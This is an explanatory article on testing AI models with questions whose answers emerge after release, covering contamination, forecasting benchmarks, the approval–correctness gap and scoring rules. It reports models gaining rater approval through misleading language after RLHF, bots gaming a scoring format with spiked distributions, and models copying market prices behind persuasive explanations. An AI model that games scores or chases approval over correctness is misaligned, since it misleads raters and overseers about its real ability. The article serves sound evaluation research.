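# Testing AI models on questions whose answers appear only after the model is released

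## What these questions are and the problem they address

A language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT or Claude, learns from a very large body of text, and its developer then releases it in a fixed version. What the model has learned is stored in its weights, numbers that training adjusts and that no longer change in the fixed version. If testers ask about something that comes to light only after the release, the model cannot answer correctly by remembering the answer. The question may call for a forecast of an event, or it may concern a research result that its discoverers have kept unpublished or a fact that did not yet exist on the day of release.

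These questions are most useful where people judge a model's answers without being able to check them. Developers pay human raters to mark good answers, and they train later versions partly on those marks (reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF). This training rewards whatever raters approve of, so approval and correctness should rise together as long as raters can tell right from wrong. When they can't, a model can also gain approval by sounding right. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) found that after RLHF, the share of responses with the top satisfaction rating rose clearly, to more than 80%, and misleading language became more frequent. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) followed two small open models through the stages of their training. Their accuracy on school arithmetic rose by as much as 56 percentage points, but the language models that read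 their explanations as raters got hardly any better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The researchers had checked these raters against only 19 students, so the finding is a reason to test human raters but can't replace that test.

Testing whether raters' approval of a model's answers keeps pace with correctness from one release to the next requires an answer key that neither the model nor the raters have seen. If the model has seen the key, its share of right answers partly measures memory. Raters who have seen it can simply approve the answers that match, so their approval doesn't measure their judgement.

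### Contamination, and why fixed tests wear out

A test is contaminated when its questions or answers are in a model's training data, so the model may answer correctly from memory. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) documents contamination in a test that OpenAI itself published. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 programming problems from 12 open-source Python projects. Each problem is based on a real issue report, and the reference answer is the fix that human programmers wrote at the time. The model receives the report and the code from before the fix, and it passes if its own change satisfies a set of tests that it cannot see. All of this material is public, and developers train models on public code.

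To test how much three models (GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash) had memorized, OpenAI had GPT-5 question them about each problem over 15 turns. For some problems, all three could reproduce the reference fix or the exact wording of the task. Given only a problem's ID, Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of the task and the corrected line of code. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment from a fix word for word.

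Another problem in the set shows how such memories can raise scores. Its hidden tests require a parameter named "edit_only", which the problem statement never explicitly calls for, so a programmer working from the statement alone could write a sound fix and fail. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django, the web software in question, had gained a parameter of that name around version 4.1. OpenAI found that models were more likely to solve problems they had seen in training, though it gave no figure for how much of any model's score comes from memory. It concluded that gains on the test increasingly reflected exposure to the test. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI stopped reporting it.

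A fixed public test loses value with each release because each new model trains on a later copy of the internet, which contains more of the test's problems, solutions and discussions of both. Forecasting questions have the same problem once their outcomes are public. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a question about whether anyone would detonate a nuclear weapon in 2023. This tests forecasting only if the model's training data stop before the end of that year. Comparisons between releases are especially affected, because the newer model may have seen the test in training when the older one had not. The difference between their scores then reflects both skill and exposure to the test, and nobody outside the developer can separate the two.

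Fresh questions protect against memorized answers, but they can still have other faults, such as an incorrect answer key. OpenAI advised developers to move to a successor test, SWE-Bench Pro, on which leading models' scores rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then withdrew the advice in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, because an audit suggested that about 30% of the tasks were broken. Many of these had tests that rejected correct solutions, and others had tests that accepted incomplete ones.

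### Approval, correctness and the gap between them

Approval here means a human rater's judgement, made before the outcome is known, that an answer is good or correct. An answer is correct if it matches the outcome or the answer key under rules written beforehand. The approval–correctness gap is the share of answers that raters approve minus the share that are correct.

In a hypothetical example, raters approve 70 of 100 answers from an older model, and 60 of the 100 prove correct, a gap of 10 points. For the next model, they approve 85 and 65 prove correct. The new model is more accurate, but the gap has doubled to 20 points. Without the correct answers, evaluators would see only the rise in approval from 70 to 85. The gap can also be negative if raters reject enough answers that later prove correct.

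The gap compares two totals, so it can miss errors that cancel out. If 60 of 100 answers are correct and raters approve 60, the gap is zero even if many of the approved answers are wrong. A fuller account should therefore also include the false-approval rate, the share of wrong answers that raters approve.

### Three kinds of question

*Forecasts* concern events that have not happened yet. Karger and colleagues give the example "Will inflation (core CPI) be above 3% next month?", where core CPI is the consumer price index without food and energy. Their ForecastBench is a constantly renewed collection of such questions. The model replies with a probability. Nobody knows the answer when the question is asked, so the testers have to wait for the statistics office to publish the figure.

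*Withheld research results* are questions whose answers are known only to the researchers who found them. *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026) contains ten questions that arose in its authors' own mathematical research, each of which they had solved with a proof of roughly five pages or less. One of the ten is whether every network of points and links contains a fairly large group of points whose links among themselves are weak compared with the network as a whole. The question defines "weak" exactly, using a number ε between 0 and 1, and "fairly large" means at least a fraction cε of all the points, where the constant c has to be the same for every network. The authors put the answers online in encrypted form and released them on 13 February 2026, about a week after the questions.

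One of the ten problems illustrates how people can approve an answer that later turns out to be wrong. OpenAI had run an unreleased model on all ten. The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI* quotes the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who counted the proof for problem 2 among six with "a high chance of being correct", based on feedback from experts. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) reports that the company judged this proof incorrect after the mathematicians' official commentary and further analysis by others. A single proof can't show how often such approvals are wrong, but the people who first approved this one had expert advice, which ordinary raters lack.

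*Facts newer than the model* are facts that anyone can look up but that came into being after the model's release. Between 2 and 5 October 2026, the First Proof project ran GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, on a later set of ten problems. On 14 October, First Proof (2026) announced that the model had solved seven. The version of Astra that took the test cannot have that number in its weights. If someone asks it closed-book (without search or other outside documents) how many problems GPT-6 Astra solved in that round, it can guess or answer "I don't know". With a search tool, it can find the announcement.

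### The timeline

Six moments matter for any of these questions, and most of the difficulties come from two of them falling in the wrong order.

The earliest date is the knowledge cutoff, which the developer states as the end of a model's training data. This date is approximate. Karger and colleagues point out that cutoffs are usually estimates based on the main body of training text, and that later rounds of training may add newer knowledge. The release date, when a fixed version of the model becomes available, is a firmer limit because that version's weights cannot contain anything later.

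Then the testers ask the model the question and lock its answer, recording it in a form that nobody can alter afterwards. Resolution is the moment when the question's answer is settled under rules written in advance. For example, a question about whether inflation will be above 3% resolves when the statistics office publishes the figure. The time between the model's answer and the resolution is the horizon. Finally, the testers score the locked answer by comparing it with the outcome.

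*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) followed this order. Every model tested had to be open to the public by 28 May 2026. The organisers ran the systems themselves between that day and 1 June, with a limit of 24 hours each and no human help, so developers could not alter the answers. About 30 mathematicians helped grade the proofs between 4 and 8 June, without knowing which system had written which proof. The results came out on 10 June, only 13 days after the release deadline, because the people who set the problems already had their own proofs and only the refereeing took time. A forecast of next year's inflation can't be graded that quickly, because the answer doesn't exist yet.

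### Live tests, and questions merely written after release

In a live test, the testers record the model's answers before anyone can look up the outcome. This is stricter than requiring the question to be written after the model's release, and people easily confuse the two.

Writing a new question does little by itself to ensure that a model hasn't already seen the answer. Any recent model has probably read the answer to a question about the 2022 World Cup many times, even if the question was written today, so the answer itself has to be new. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, distinguishes two ways an outcome can reach a forecast. In parametric leakage, the outcome is in the training data and so in the weights. In feature leakage, the model gets the outcome when it is asked the question, through material that was not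 yet available at the date from which it is supposed to be forecasting. Using events that happened after the model's release prevents only parametric leakage, because a model with a search engine could still look up any outcome known before the test.

Raters can use the same search engine as the model. If they grade an answer about last month's inflation figure, they can look the figure up in a minute, and their approval then reflects what they found rather than their own judgment. This damages a measurement of the gap as much as a leak to the model does, perhaps more, because it makes the raters look like excellent judges. In a live test, neither the raters nor the model can look up the answer because it isn't known yet.

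Testers can also use questions that have already resolved, so they don't have to wait for the answers. In a replay, also known as backtesting, they ask such a question and show the model only documents from before a chosen date. The validity of the result depends on how well they keep out later material and on whether the model was released before the outcome.

### The Brier score

A question with a fixed answer needs only a mark for right or wrong. A forecast comes as a probability, and the usual way to score it is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome:

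(p − y)²

Here p is the stated probability, and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A lower score is better. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.8 that inflation will be above 3%. If inflation is above 3%, the score is (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04. If it is not, the score is (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64. The model's overall score is its average over many questions.

A forecaster who answers 0.5 to every question always scores 0.25, because the squared error is 0.5² = 0.25 whether or not the event happens. This makes 0.25 the natural reference value. A higher average is worse than answering 0.5 every time without reading the questions.

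The squaring has a purpose: it makes honesty the best policy. If the true chance of an event is q, a forecaster who states p can expect a score of

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

and this is smallest when p equals q. Shading the forecast up or down only adds to the first term. The second term stays whatever the forecaster does. Someone who knows that the chance is exactly 0.8, and says so, still expects a score of 0.16, because one time in five the event will fail to occur. A single forecast of 0.8 followed by a "no" is therefore weak evidence of a mistake, and a rater who approved of it has not clearly approved of a wrong answer. The approval–correctness gap applies directly to answers that are right or wrong. Applying it to probabilities takes either a rule for turning them into such answers or a long run of forecasts.

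## Why the answer cannot be in the model's weights, and the exceptions

A model version's weights are fixed at its release, so if the outcome of a question becomes public only afterwards, no text in the training data can have reported it. This holds even if the developer discloses nothing about its data. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats the release date as a strict upper limit on what a model's training can have covered. The paper allows one exception, for system prompts that change later.

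The relevant date is when the outcome first becomes public, which can be before the official resolution. *OracleProto* (Ma, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) turned 300 resolved questions back into forecasting tasks. For one question, about a race in Monaco, a report of the race was dated one day before the recorded resolution. An answer known only privately does not cause this problem. The First Proof mathematicians had their proofs before they tested any model, but the guarantee still held because nobody had published them.

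### What the model may know anyway

The guarantee covers only the outcome. In May 2023, users of Manifold Markets, a prediction site that runs on play money, began betting on whether an AI would win at least a bronze medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025, and explained their reasoning. A model released in 2024 may have been trained on those bets and arguments, though not on the result. This matters most when testers compare a model's forecasts with market prices, because the model may be copying those prices.

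Training also teaches a model how often things happen. If someone asks whether an earthquake of magnitude 9.3 or more will strike next year, a model that knows how rare such earthquakes are can answer "no" and will almost always be right. Ma and colleagues tested four models without search on 300 questions that all resolved after each model's recorded knowledge cutoff, and the models still scored between 41 and 45 out of 100. Some of that is luck, because every question had a fixed set of options, but background knowledge probably accounts for some of it too.

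A model's knowledge of base rates does not in itself distort a measurement of the gap between approval and correctness, because an answer is right or wrong however the model arrived at it. But questions that anyone can answer from a base rate yield few wrong answers for raters to approve by mistake.

### Why the stated cutoff is a weaker bound

Developers state a cutoff to warn users when a model's answers become unreliable, not to help people keep test questions apart from training data. Later training can add newer knowledge. This includes training on people's preferences between answers, since people who compare answers in spring will sometimes compare answers about that spring's news. Paleka and colleagues expect only a small amount of newer information to enter this way. Some developers, such as the French company Mistral, give no explicit cutoff for their models.

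Paleka and colleagues tested this on the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, for which OpenAI states a cutoff of October 2023. Asked when Joe Biden met Xi Jinping in 2023, the model first replied that there was no public record of a specific meeting. The researchers then added a one-sentence system prompt (text that the model reads before the user's question) saying that the model's knowledge cutoff was November 2023. The model now answered that the two had met in San Francisco on 15 November 2023. The meeting was not announced until 8 November, so the model seems to have learned the date from data after its stated cutoff. The researchers don't claim to have proved this. The press was already discussing a November visit by Xi in October, and the model may have guessed the most likely day.

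Whichever explanation is right, the release date is still a valid bound, because the meeting took place almost nine months before this version came out. GPT-5.4 came out in March 2026, about seven months after its stated cutoff of August 2025. Questions that resolved between those dates look safe by the stated cutoff, but the release date doesn't rule out that the model was trained on their answers.

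### System prompts and changing versions

A model can also get news from its system prompt. Anthropic's chat service, Claude.ai, reportedly ran a model with a November 2024 cutoff using a system prompt that included the fact that Donald Trump was president and had taken office on 20 January 2025. A developer can change the system prompt at any time after release, so it may contain answers that appeared after the release date. Testers can reduce this risk by using their own system prompt and saving a copy with the model's responses.

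A model's name does not always identify its weights. Paleka and colleagues tested the GPT-4o version dated 6 August 2024, while *WORLDREASONER* (Chi, Chamoun and colleagues, 2026) tested the one dated 20 November 2024. Both versions have the same stated cutoff, but an event in September 2024 would fall after the first version's date and before the second's. If a service accepts the plain name "GPT-4o" and the developer changes which version that name refers to, testers may not notice.

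According to Paleka and colleagues, the vast majority of providers leave a version's weights unchanged after release. Testers can ensure this themselves with open-weight models, which anyone can download. If so, silent changes are uncommon but still a risk to guard against. They add that if developers began to update hosted models continuously, replaying resolved questions might become impossible.

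### How much memory can add to a score

*LEAF* (Tan, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect using share prices. It gave Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 past prices without any news and asked whether each share would rise, fall or stay roughly flat. Forecasts were one or two days ahead for large companies and three or six months ahead for mid-sized ones. A finer version of the task had five possible answers, to separate strong moves from moderate ones. The researchers ran every test on January 2023 to June 2024, before the models' cutoffs, and again on October 2025 to April 2026.

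In the version with three answers, Gemini's six-month forecasts were right 92.4% of the time in the earlier period and 46.0% in the later one, a relative gain of 101% (92.4 divided by 46.0, minus 1). Accuracy was higher in the earlier period in all 16 such comparisons, which cover two models, two versions of the task and four horizons. *LEAF* describes the inflation as "up to 147%" in its introduction but later calls the same number an average, and the published accuracies confirm that 147% is the average. The individual gains run from 18% to 770%, with a median of about 99%.

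A few very low scores account for much of the average. In the version with five answers, Claude's six-month forecasts were right 68.4% of the time in the earlier period and only 7.9% in the later one, far below the 20% expected from random guessing. Even a small difference is a large percentage of a score that low. Tan and colleagues found that models rarely predicted strong moves in forecasts of this kind, although strong moves made up almost three quarters of the outcomes. Market conditions also differed between the two periods, and a model that mostly predicts rises will score better in a rising market. Neither the low scores nor the change in the market easily explains how Gemini could get the direction right 92% of the time from past prices, so memory remains the most likely main cause. Claude Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026, about four months into the six-month later period, and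 any leak from those four months would make the measured effect too small.

Chi and colleagues gave several models the same 120 resolved questions about news events, without search or tools. They then recalculated each model's accuracy, leaving out the questions that had opened before that model's stated cutoff. The table shows four of the models, with the number of questions in brackets. The last column is calculated from the other figures.

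| Model | Stated cutoff | All questions | Opened after the cutoff | Opened before the cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | August 2025 | 69.2% (120) | 52.7% (55) | about 83% (65) |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | May 2025 | 65.0% (120) | 54.4% (68) | about 79% (52) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | January 2025 | 67.5% (120) | 66.7% (108) | about 75% (12) |
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | 53.3% (120) | 53.4% (118) | too few (2) |

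GPT-5.4's fall from 69.2% to 52.7% understates the gap between older and newer questions, because the first figure includes the 55 newer ones. On the 65 older questions alone, the model was right about 83% of the time, roughly 30 points higher than on the newer ones. With so few questions, each figure is uncertain by roughly ten points, but chance alone is very unlikely to produce a 30-point difference.

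Memory may not explain all of that difference. The older questions may simply be easier. A question that opened before August 2025 may also have resolved months later, so the model could have read useful early news but not the outcome. Gemini 3 Pro's result is weak evidence that difficulty plays a part. Its stated cutoff is seven months earlier than GPT-5.4's, but it answered 81 of the 120 questions correctly, and GPT-5.4 answered 83. If seven more months of news helped a lot, GPT-5.4 should have led by more, unless it is the weaker forecaster. A cleaner test would give both groups of questions to a model whose training ended before any of them opened. If that model also did better on the older group, the older questions would be easier.

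Chi and colleagues filtered questions by stated cutoff, not release date. Most of the questions in their full collection of 345 resolved between December 2025 and February 2026, shortly before GPT-5.4 came out, so even the 52.7% may partly reflect memorized answers.

This changes the gap between approval and correctness. Suppose raters approve 75% of GPT-5.4's answers to both the newer and the older questions. Approval would then exceed correctness by 22 points on the newer questions and fall 8 points below it on the older ones. An evaluator who used only the older questions would conclude that the raters were too strict.

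One way to separate memory from a change in difficulty is to compare the model with a method that cannot have memorized the answers. *Zero-shot time-series foundation models against the Khepri v1.5 baselines* (Nicolaysen, 2026) tested three models that forecast series of numbers instead of producing text. The models predicted, four days ahead, the carbon dioxide emitted per unit of electricity in nine Nordic zones. On data from 2025, which they might have seen in training, their errors were 1.0 to 1.3 percentage points lower than those of two conventional methods. On data from after the release of all three models, the lead was 0.7 to 1.3 points. If the models had memorized the 2025 data, their lead should have shrunk clearly on the new data. It shrank by at most 0.4 points, which was not statistically significant. But the new data allowed only 14 starting dates, against 361 for 2025, so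 the comparison could easily have missed a moderate effect.

### What evaluators can check

The first precaution is to record exactly which model answered. For open-weight models, Nicolaysen noted the revision code of each set of weights. For a hosted model, the nearest equivalent is the dated version name, together with the system prompt and a list of the tools the model could use.

Testers also need proof of when the model answered. Nicolaysen later began a daily log in which a program stores each new set of forecasts with a hash, a short code that is computed from the file and changes if anyone alters a single character. A public service called OpenTimestamps then certifies when that hash existed. If the program misses a day, the log records the gap and nobody fills it in later. This prevents testers from quietly adding a good forecast after the event.

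Where testers have to rely on a stated cutoff, Paleka and colleagues recommend a buffer of a few months after it. That may be too short, since about ten months passed between GPT-4o's cutoff and the release of the version they tested, and about seven for GPT-5.4. Using only questions that resolved after the release removes the need to guess but leaves fewer questions. Testers also have to set the limit separately for each model, because a question that is valid for an older model may be useless for a newer one. Ma and colleagues therefore admit a question only if the model's recorded knowledge ends no later than the day from which it is supposed to be forecasting.

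A closed-book test can show whether a model knows more than its cutoff suggests. *LLMLagBench* (2025) contains 1,713 questions about dated news events, such as who was shot dead outside a New York hotel on 4 December 2024. It estimates where a model's knowledge ends by finding the date after which the model's accuracy drops sharply. The answers must be hard to guess. The program that drafted the questions sometimes produced trivial ones about regularly scheduled events, which a model could answer without having read any news. Yes/no questions also work poorly because a guess is right half the time.

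A failed closed-book test doesn't prove that the knowledge is missing. *ViAdminShift* (2026) tested 16 models on a 2025 reform that redrew Vietnam's administrative map. When asked about units that the reform had merged into others, twelve models gave only the old map in at least 89% of their answers. In the other four, this share ranged from 6% to 70%, and a system prompt with a date after the reform lowered it to between 0 and 38%. A date contains no information about the map, so the newer knowledge must already have been in the weights. Naming the reform in the question also elicited knowledge that a plain question did not. Evaluators should ask in several ways, with and without a later date in the prompt, and treat a correct detail as much stronger evidence that the model has the knowledge than a wrong detail is that it lacks it.

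Telling a model to ignore what it learned after a certain date is no substitute for these checks. *ViAdminShift* cites an experiment by Gao and colleagues (2025), who told models that were not using step-by-step reasoning to act as if their knowledge ended earlier. When the question was only causally related to a later event, the instruction suppressed the later knowledge in 19% of cases.

### Why a live test is still stronger

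If testers use only questions that resolved after the release but run the model once the outcomes are public, the model cannot contain those outcomes, provided that the version, the system prompt and the dates are what the testers believe them to be. A live test, run before anyone knows the outcomes, doesn't depend on those assumptions, because even a model changed the day before could not contain them.

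Public outcomes can also affect a test through search or the testers' choice of questions, and raters can look them up. The testers know the results, so even without intending to cheat, they can change a prompt, repeat a run or drop an awkward question until the scores look reasonable. Nicolaysen limited this freedom by timestamping the analysis plan before running any of the three models. The paper still says its test on post-release data "is not a live evaluation", because the models made their forecasts after the true values were known. The daily log comes closer to one because it records each forecast a few hours after its midnight starting point, when most of the 96 hours to be predicted are still ahead.

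## Forecasting questions, from wording to score

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) has run ForecastBench, a live forecasting test, since 2024. Every night its software collects new questions from nine sources. Four are prediction markets or forecasting sites, where people bet on events or estimate their chances. The other five are databases, and the software uses templates to turn their figures into questions.

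### One question's path through ForecastBench

One example is a question about protests in Niger, drawn from ACLED, a database of conflicts and protests around the world. Paleka and colleagues reproduce the template, which asks whether a country will have more protests in the 30 days before the resolution date than its 30-day average over the 360 days before forecasts are due. If ACLED lists 120 protests in Niger over those 360 days, the average is 10, and the question resolves "yes" if the later count is 11 or more. This wording leaves little to interpret, because it fixes the place, period and threshold, and the question relies on ACLED for what counts as a protest.

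The question goes into a bank that held 6,435 questions when Karger and colleagues described it, half of them from ACLED. A language model sorts the bank by topic and removes poor questions. Every two weeks the organisers draw a set from it. In the original design, they took the same number from each source so that ACLED questions would not dominate the set. Half of the 1,000 questions were pairs, such as whether the US stock market would reach a record high and whether the US would enter a recession, and forecasters had to give the probability of each combination of answers. According to *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a forum post that analyses the benchmark's scores, a set had 500 questions by August 2026, half from markets and half from databases.

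The organisers finalise each question set ten days before forecasts are due, which leaves time to survey human forecasters. Teams with AI systems receive it 24 hours before the deadline, too late to work through hundreds of questions by hand. For the Niger question, a system must give eight probabilities, one for each resolution date, from seven days to ten years after the deadline. If it leaves one out, the organisers enter 0.5.

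When a resolution date arrives, the software looks up the count and calculates the Brier score. A system that gave a probability of 0.7 scores 0.09 if Niger had 11 protests and 0.49 if it had 10. The software uses the latest data available, so if ACLED later adds a protest it had missed, the answer and the score can change.

In the seven-day version of this question, 23 of the 30 days before the resolution date fall before the forecast deadline, so a system that reads recent data can look up much of the count. The whole count lies in the future only in versions of 30 days or longer.

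The platform supplies the wording and rules for a market question, such as "Will a Democrat win the 2028 US presidential election?", and the system gives a single probability. The organisers also show forecasters the market price from the day they fixed the question set. A forecast gets its final score only after the platform settles the question. Until then, under the original rules, it received a provisional score equal to the squared difference between the forecast and the previous day's market price.

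### FutureEval's contest between bots and professionals

The forecasting site Metaculus compares AI systems with people who answer the same questions at almost the same time. It has held tournaments of this kind since 2024, and in February 2026 it presented them and a leaderboard of individual models under the name FutureEval (Metaculus, 2026). Developers compete for prizes by entering bots, programs that search for information and submit forecasts. Ten professional forecasters, whom Metaculus calls Pros and chooses for their record on the site, answer some of the same questions.

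Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* reports that 173 bots competed on 297 questions in the spring 2026 tournament, and that the Pros answered 99 of them. One question was "Will Anthropic be a designated supply chain risk on May 1, 2026?" (the answer was yes), and another asked for the average US gasoline price in April. A new question opened every two hours, and the bots had 90 minutes to answer it. The Pros had three days and could discuss each question among themselves. Metaculus hid their forecasts from the bots to prevent copying.

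To compare the two sides, Metaculus forms a team from the ten bots that did best on the questions the Pros did not answer. For yes/no questions, each team's forecast is the median of its members' forecasts. If the event happens, the bot team's head-to-head score is

100 × ln(bot team's probability ÷ Pro team's probability)

With probabilities of 0.60 and 0.66, this comes to about −9.5. If the event does not happen, the score uses the probabilities of "no", here 0.40 and 0.34, and the bots get about +16.3. A score of zero means both teams gave the same probability to what happened.

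FRI can score hundreds of systems on thousands of questions. But the superforecasters it uses as a human benchmark (people with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments) answered only one set of questions, in July 2024. FutureEval has made a new comparison with humans in most seasons, but on only about a hundred questions each time.

### What the scoring rules reward

The Brier score rewards honest probabilities, as the derivation in the first section showed. FutureEval relies on another rule with the same property, the log score, which is ln p if the event happens and ln(1 − p) if it does not. Higher is better. If the true chance is q, a forecaster who states p can expect

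q ln p + (1 − q) ln(1 − p)

The slope of this expression is q/p − (1 − q)/(1 − p), which is zero only when p equals q. The expected score is highest there, so forecasters do best by stating the probability they believe.

The log score penalizes extreme confidence in a wrong forecast more heavily than the Brier score does. If an event fails to happen, raising the forecast from 0.99 to 0.999 barely worsens the Brier score, from 0.98 to 0.998, but lowers the log score from −4.6 to −6.9. A forecast of exactly 1 gets a log score of minus infinity.

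Plain accuracy, the share of forecasts on the right side of 50%, gives no such reason to be honest. If the true chance is 0.6, a forecaster who says 0.51 and one who says 0.99 are both right 60% of the time, but someone who relies on the 0.99 forecast will take far greater risks. A developer who trained or selected models for accuracy alone would not penalize them for sounding too certain, and raters may favor answers that sound certain.

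Calibration can also mislead. A forecaster is well calibrated if, for example, events it gives a 10% chance happen about 10% of the time. Paleka and colleagues imagine 100 questions asking whether each of 100 cardinals will become Pope. A forecaster who gives every cardinal 1% is perfectly calibrated without any information about the candidates. A better-informed forecaster gives 10% to each of five favourites, including the eventual Pope, and about 0.5% to each of the others. One of the five favourites wins, a rate of 20% rather than the predicted 10%, so this forecaster looks worse calibrated. The informed forecaster still gets the better (lower) Brier score, about 0.0085 compared with 0.0099.

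But a Brier average depends heavily on the base rates in the set. A forecaster who always states the correct base rate b can expect a score of b(1 − b), which is 0.25 for events with an even chance and 0.0475 for events with a 5% chance. Paleka and colleagues consider a set with 50 questions of each sort. A model that predicts the rare events perfectly but gives only the base rate for the even-chance events averages 0.125. A model that gives only the base rate for the rare events but improves from 0.25 to 0.15 on the even-chance events averages about 0.10 and ranks higher. The first model is more useful for warning of rare disasters, despite its worse average. For the same reason, comparing models by their averages on different sets is unreliable without correcting for the sets' difficulty.

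Forecasters can exploit even a proper scoring rule if the question has the wrong format. Some FutureEval questions had whole-number answers, such as Airbus's monthly aircraft deliveries, but the site treated them as points on a continuous scale. Some bots put all their probability on whole numbers, in a row of spikes that Metaculus calls a "porcupine distribution". This raised their scores even though they had no better information about the outcome, and people entering forecasts by mouse could hardly do the same. Metaculus now converts such questions to a format that removes the advantage.

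### Wrong outcomes, and people who can change them

These rules all assume that the recorded outcome is correct. Paleka and colleagues report that Polymarket, where people bet real money, has repeatedly settled questions wrongly or controversially. A method that settled questions automatically by web search got 1 to 5% of them wrong. Metaculus annulled 30 of its 327 questions in spring 2026. Annulling a question avoids scoring it incorrectly, but if unclear situations are also hard to forecast, the remaining questions are easier than the original set.

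Errors in the record also change which forecast scores best. If a share η of outcomes is the wrong way round, an event with a true chance q has this chance of a "yes" in the record:

η + (1 − 2η)q

With q = 0.99 and η = 0.03, this is about 0.96. A forecaster who believes the probability is 0.99 can therefore expect a better score by saying 0.96. Paleka and colleagues calculate the effect for the log score, assuming that true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. With 3% of outcomes wrong, a forecaster would gain by keeping every forecast between about 5.7% and 94.3%.

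A small error rate in the recorded outcomes can greatly distort a measurement of false approval. Suppose 90 of 100 answers are correct and perfect raters approve exactly those 90. If the testers get 3% of the outcomes wrong, they will mark about 2.7 of the correct answers as wrong, along with about 9.7 of the 10 wrong answers. The raters approved 2.7 of these 12.4 answers, so their false-approval rate appears to be 22%, although they made no mistakes.

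Some people can also influence the outcome. Manifold, the play-money site, has many questions such as "Will I go to the gym today?", and its help page suggests betting "yes" on one's own goals for motivation. ForecastBench's filter is meant to remove questions of this kind, but others are harder to avoid. FutureEval included a question on whether OpenAI would file for a stock market listing before 15 March 2026. People at OpenAI could know or even decide the answer, and many of the bots ran on OpenAI's models.

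The resolver, whoever or whatever settles the question, is another weak point. Some ForecastBench questions resolve "according to Wikipedia", such as whether a swimmer still holds a world record, and someone could edit the page shortly before the software reads it. Where people settle unclear cases, traders with money at stake have a reason to lobby them or supply misleading evidence. A trader could also push the price in a thinly traded market towards a forecast to improve its provisional score, though FRI makes this more expensive by choosing actively traded questions. These abuses are possible under the rules, but they are not drawn from reported cases. Testers can reduce the risks by choosing outcomes that no entrant controls, keeping a copy of the source page and barring anyone with a stake from settling the question.

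### High scores without good judgement

The simplest way to score well is to repeat the market price. ForecastBench's leaderboard converts Brier scores to an index on which perfect forecasts get 100 and answering 50% every time gets 50. Dominus calculates that merely repeating the price in the prompt would have scored 70.93 on market questions in August 2026. Three quarters of the leaderboard's 273 entries scored no higher.

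FRI also runs its own models twice on the same questions, once with the price and once without. Their median score was 68.1 with the price and 51.5 without it, which is close to the score for answering 50% every time. Nearly all of their apparent skill came from the price, and they would have scored higher by copying it exactly.

*Not So Fast*, by Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' forecasts, points to a similar sign of copying. It notes that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices in its prompts, where 1 would be perfect. Dominus cautions that resembling a price doesn't prove copying, since a good forecaster will often agree with a good market. The superforecasters had the price too, and one wrote that the current 36% seemed about right.

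Copying market prices is a particular problem for anyone who studies raters' approval. A model can take its probability from a market and then write a persuasive explanation for it. If the forecast scores well, the traders deserve the credit, and the score doesn't show whether the explanation that raters approved was sound. Paleka and colleagues propose giving every system the market price and measuring only how much its forecast improves on that price.

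An entrant can also gamble on one event that affects many questions. In September 2024, the answers to many questions about American politics in 2025 depended on who would win the presidential election. An honest forecaster would average over both possible winners. An entrant who treated one candidate's victory as certain would do either very well or very badly on those questions as a group.

Paleka and colleagues illustrate this with coins. Someone secretly picks one of two coins with equal chance, one that lands heads two thirds of the time and one that does so one third of the time, and flips it many times. An honest forecaster says 0.5 for every flip and gets a Brier score of 0.25. A gambler who always says 2/3 expects 0.22 if the coin favours heads and 0.33 if it favours tails. The gambler's average over the two cases, 0.28, is worse than the honest score. But if another gambler always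 says 1/3, one of the two gamblers will almost certainly win a long contest, and the honest forecaster will come second. (The paper uses the log score, which gives the same order.)

The winner of one 2022 contest said that he had chosen his answers to maximise his chance of winning rather than the accuracy of each answer. Paleka and colleagues leave open whether language models do anything similar. A model with a consistent bias could also win without any strategy, if events happen to match its bias. Testing over several separate periods helps, because the same gamble or bias is unlikely to succeed every time. Metaculus gives some related questions less weight in its bot ranking for a similar reason.

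With enough entrants, luck alone will put someone at the top. Dominus tested 527 forecasters on ForecastBench's market questions, and two of them, the superforecasters and an entry from the forecasting startup Cassi AI, beat the market price by a margin that would look significant in a single test. But about 90 of the 527 performed close enough to the market price that they might truly be no better or worse than it, and chance alone should put about two of those 90 that far ahead.

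Dominus argues that the superforecasters and Cassi still deserve attention because others had singled them out before the analysis. This is convincing for the superforecasters, whom FRI chose as its benchmark in 2024, but the argument is weaker for Cassi. FRI had singled out Cassi because it was already leading the board, and that lead could have been partly luck. FutureEval avoids this problem by using one group of questions to choose its bot team and another to test it.

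A weak field can also make an entrant look better than it is. In the Metaculus Cup, an open contest between people and bots, one of Metaculus's own bots came 33rd in spring 2026 against 1,130 people, which puts it in the top 3%. But Metaculus's *AI Forecasting in 2026* adds that the bot also came 33rd against only the 54 people who had answered more than three quarters of the questions, so most of the people it beat had skipped at least a quarter of them.

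### How many questions a comparison needs

The number depends on the size of the difference that testers want to detect and on how much it varies between questions. Suppose one model's true average Brier score is 0.02 lower than another's. On single questions, the difference between their scores has a standard deviation (its typical distance from the average) of 0.15. The testers want an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and no more than a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is none. They need

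n = ((1.96 + 0.84) × 0.15 ÷ 0.02)² = 21² = 441

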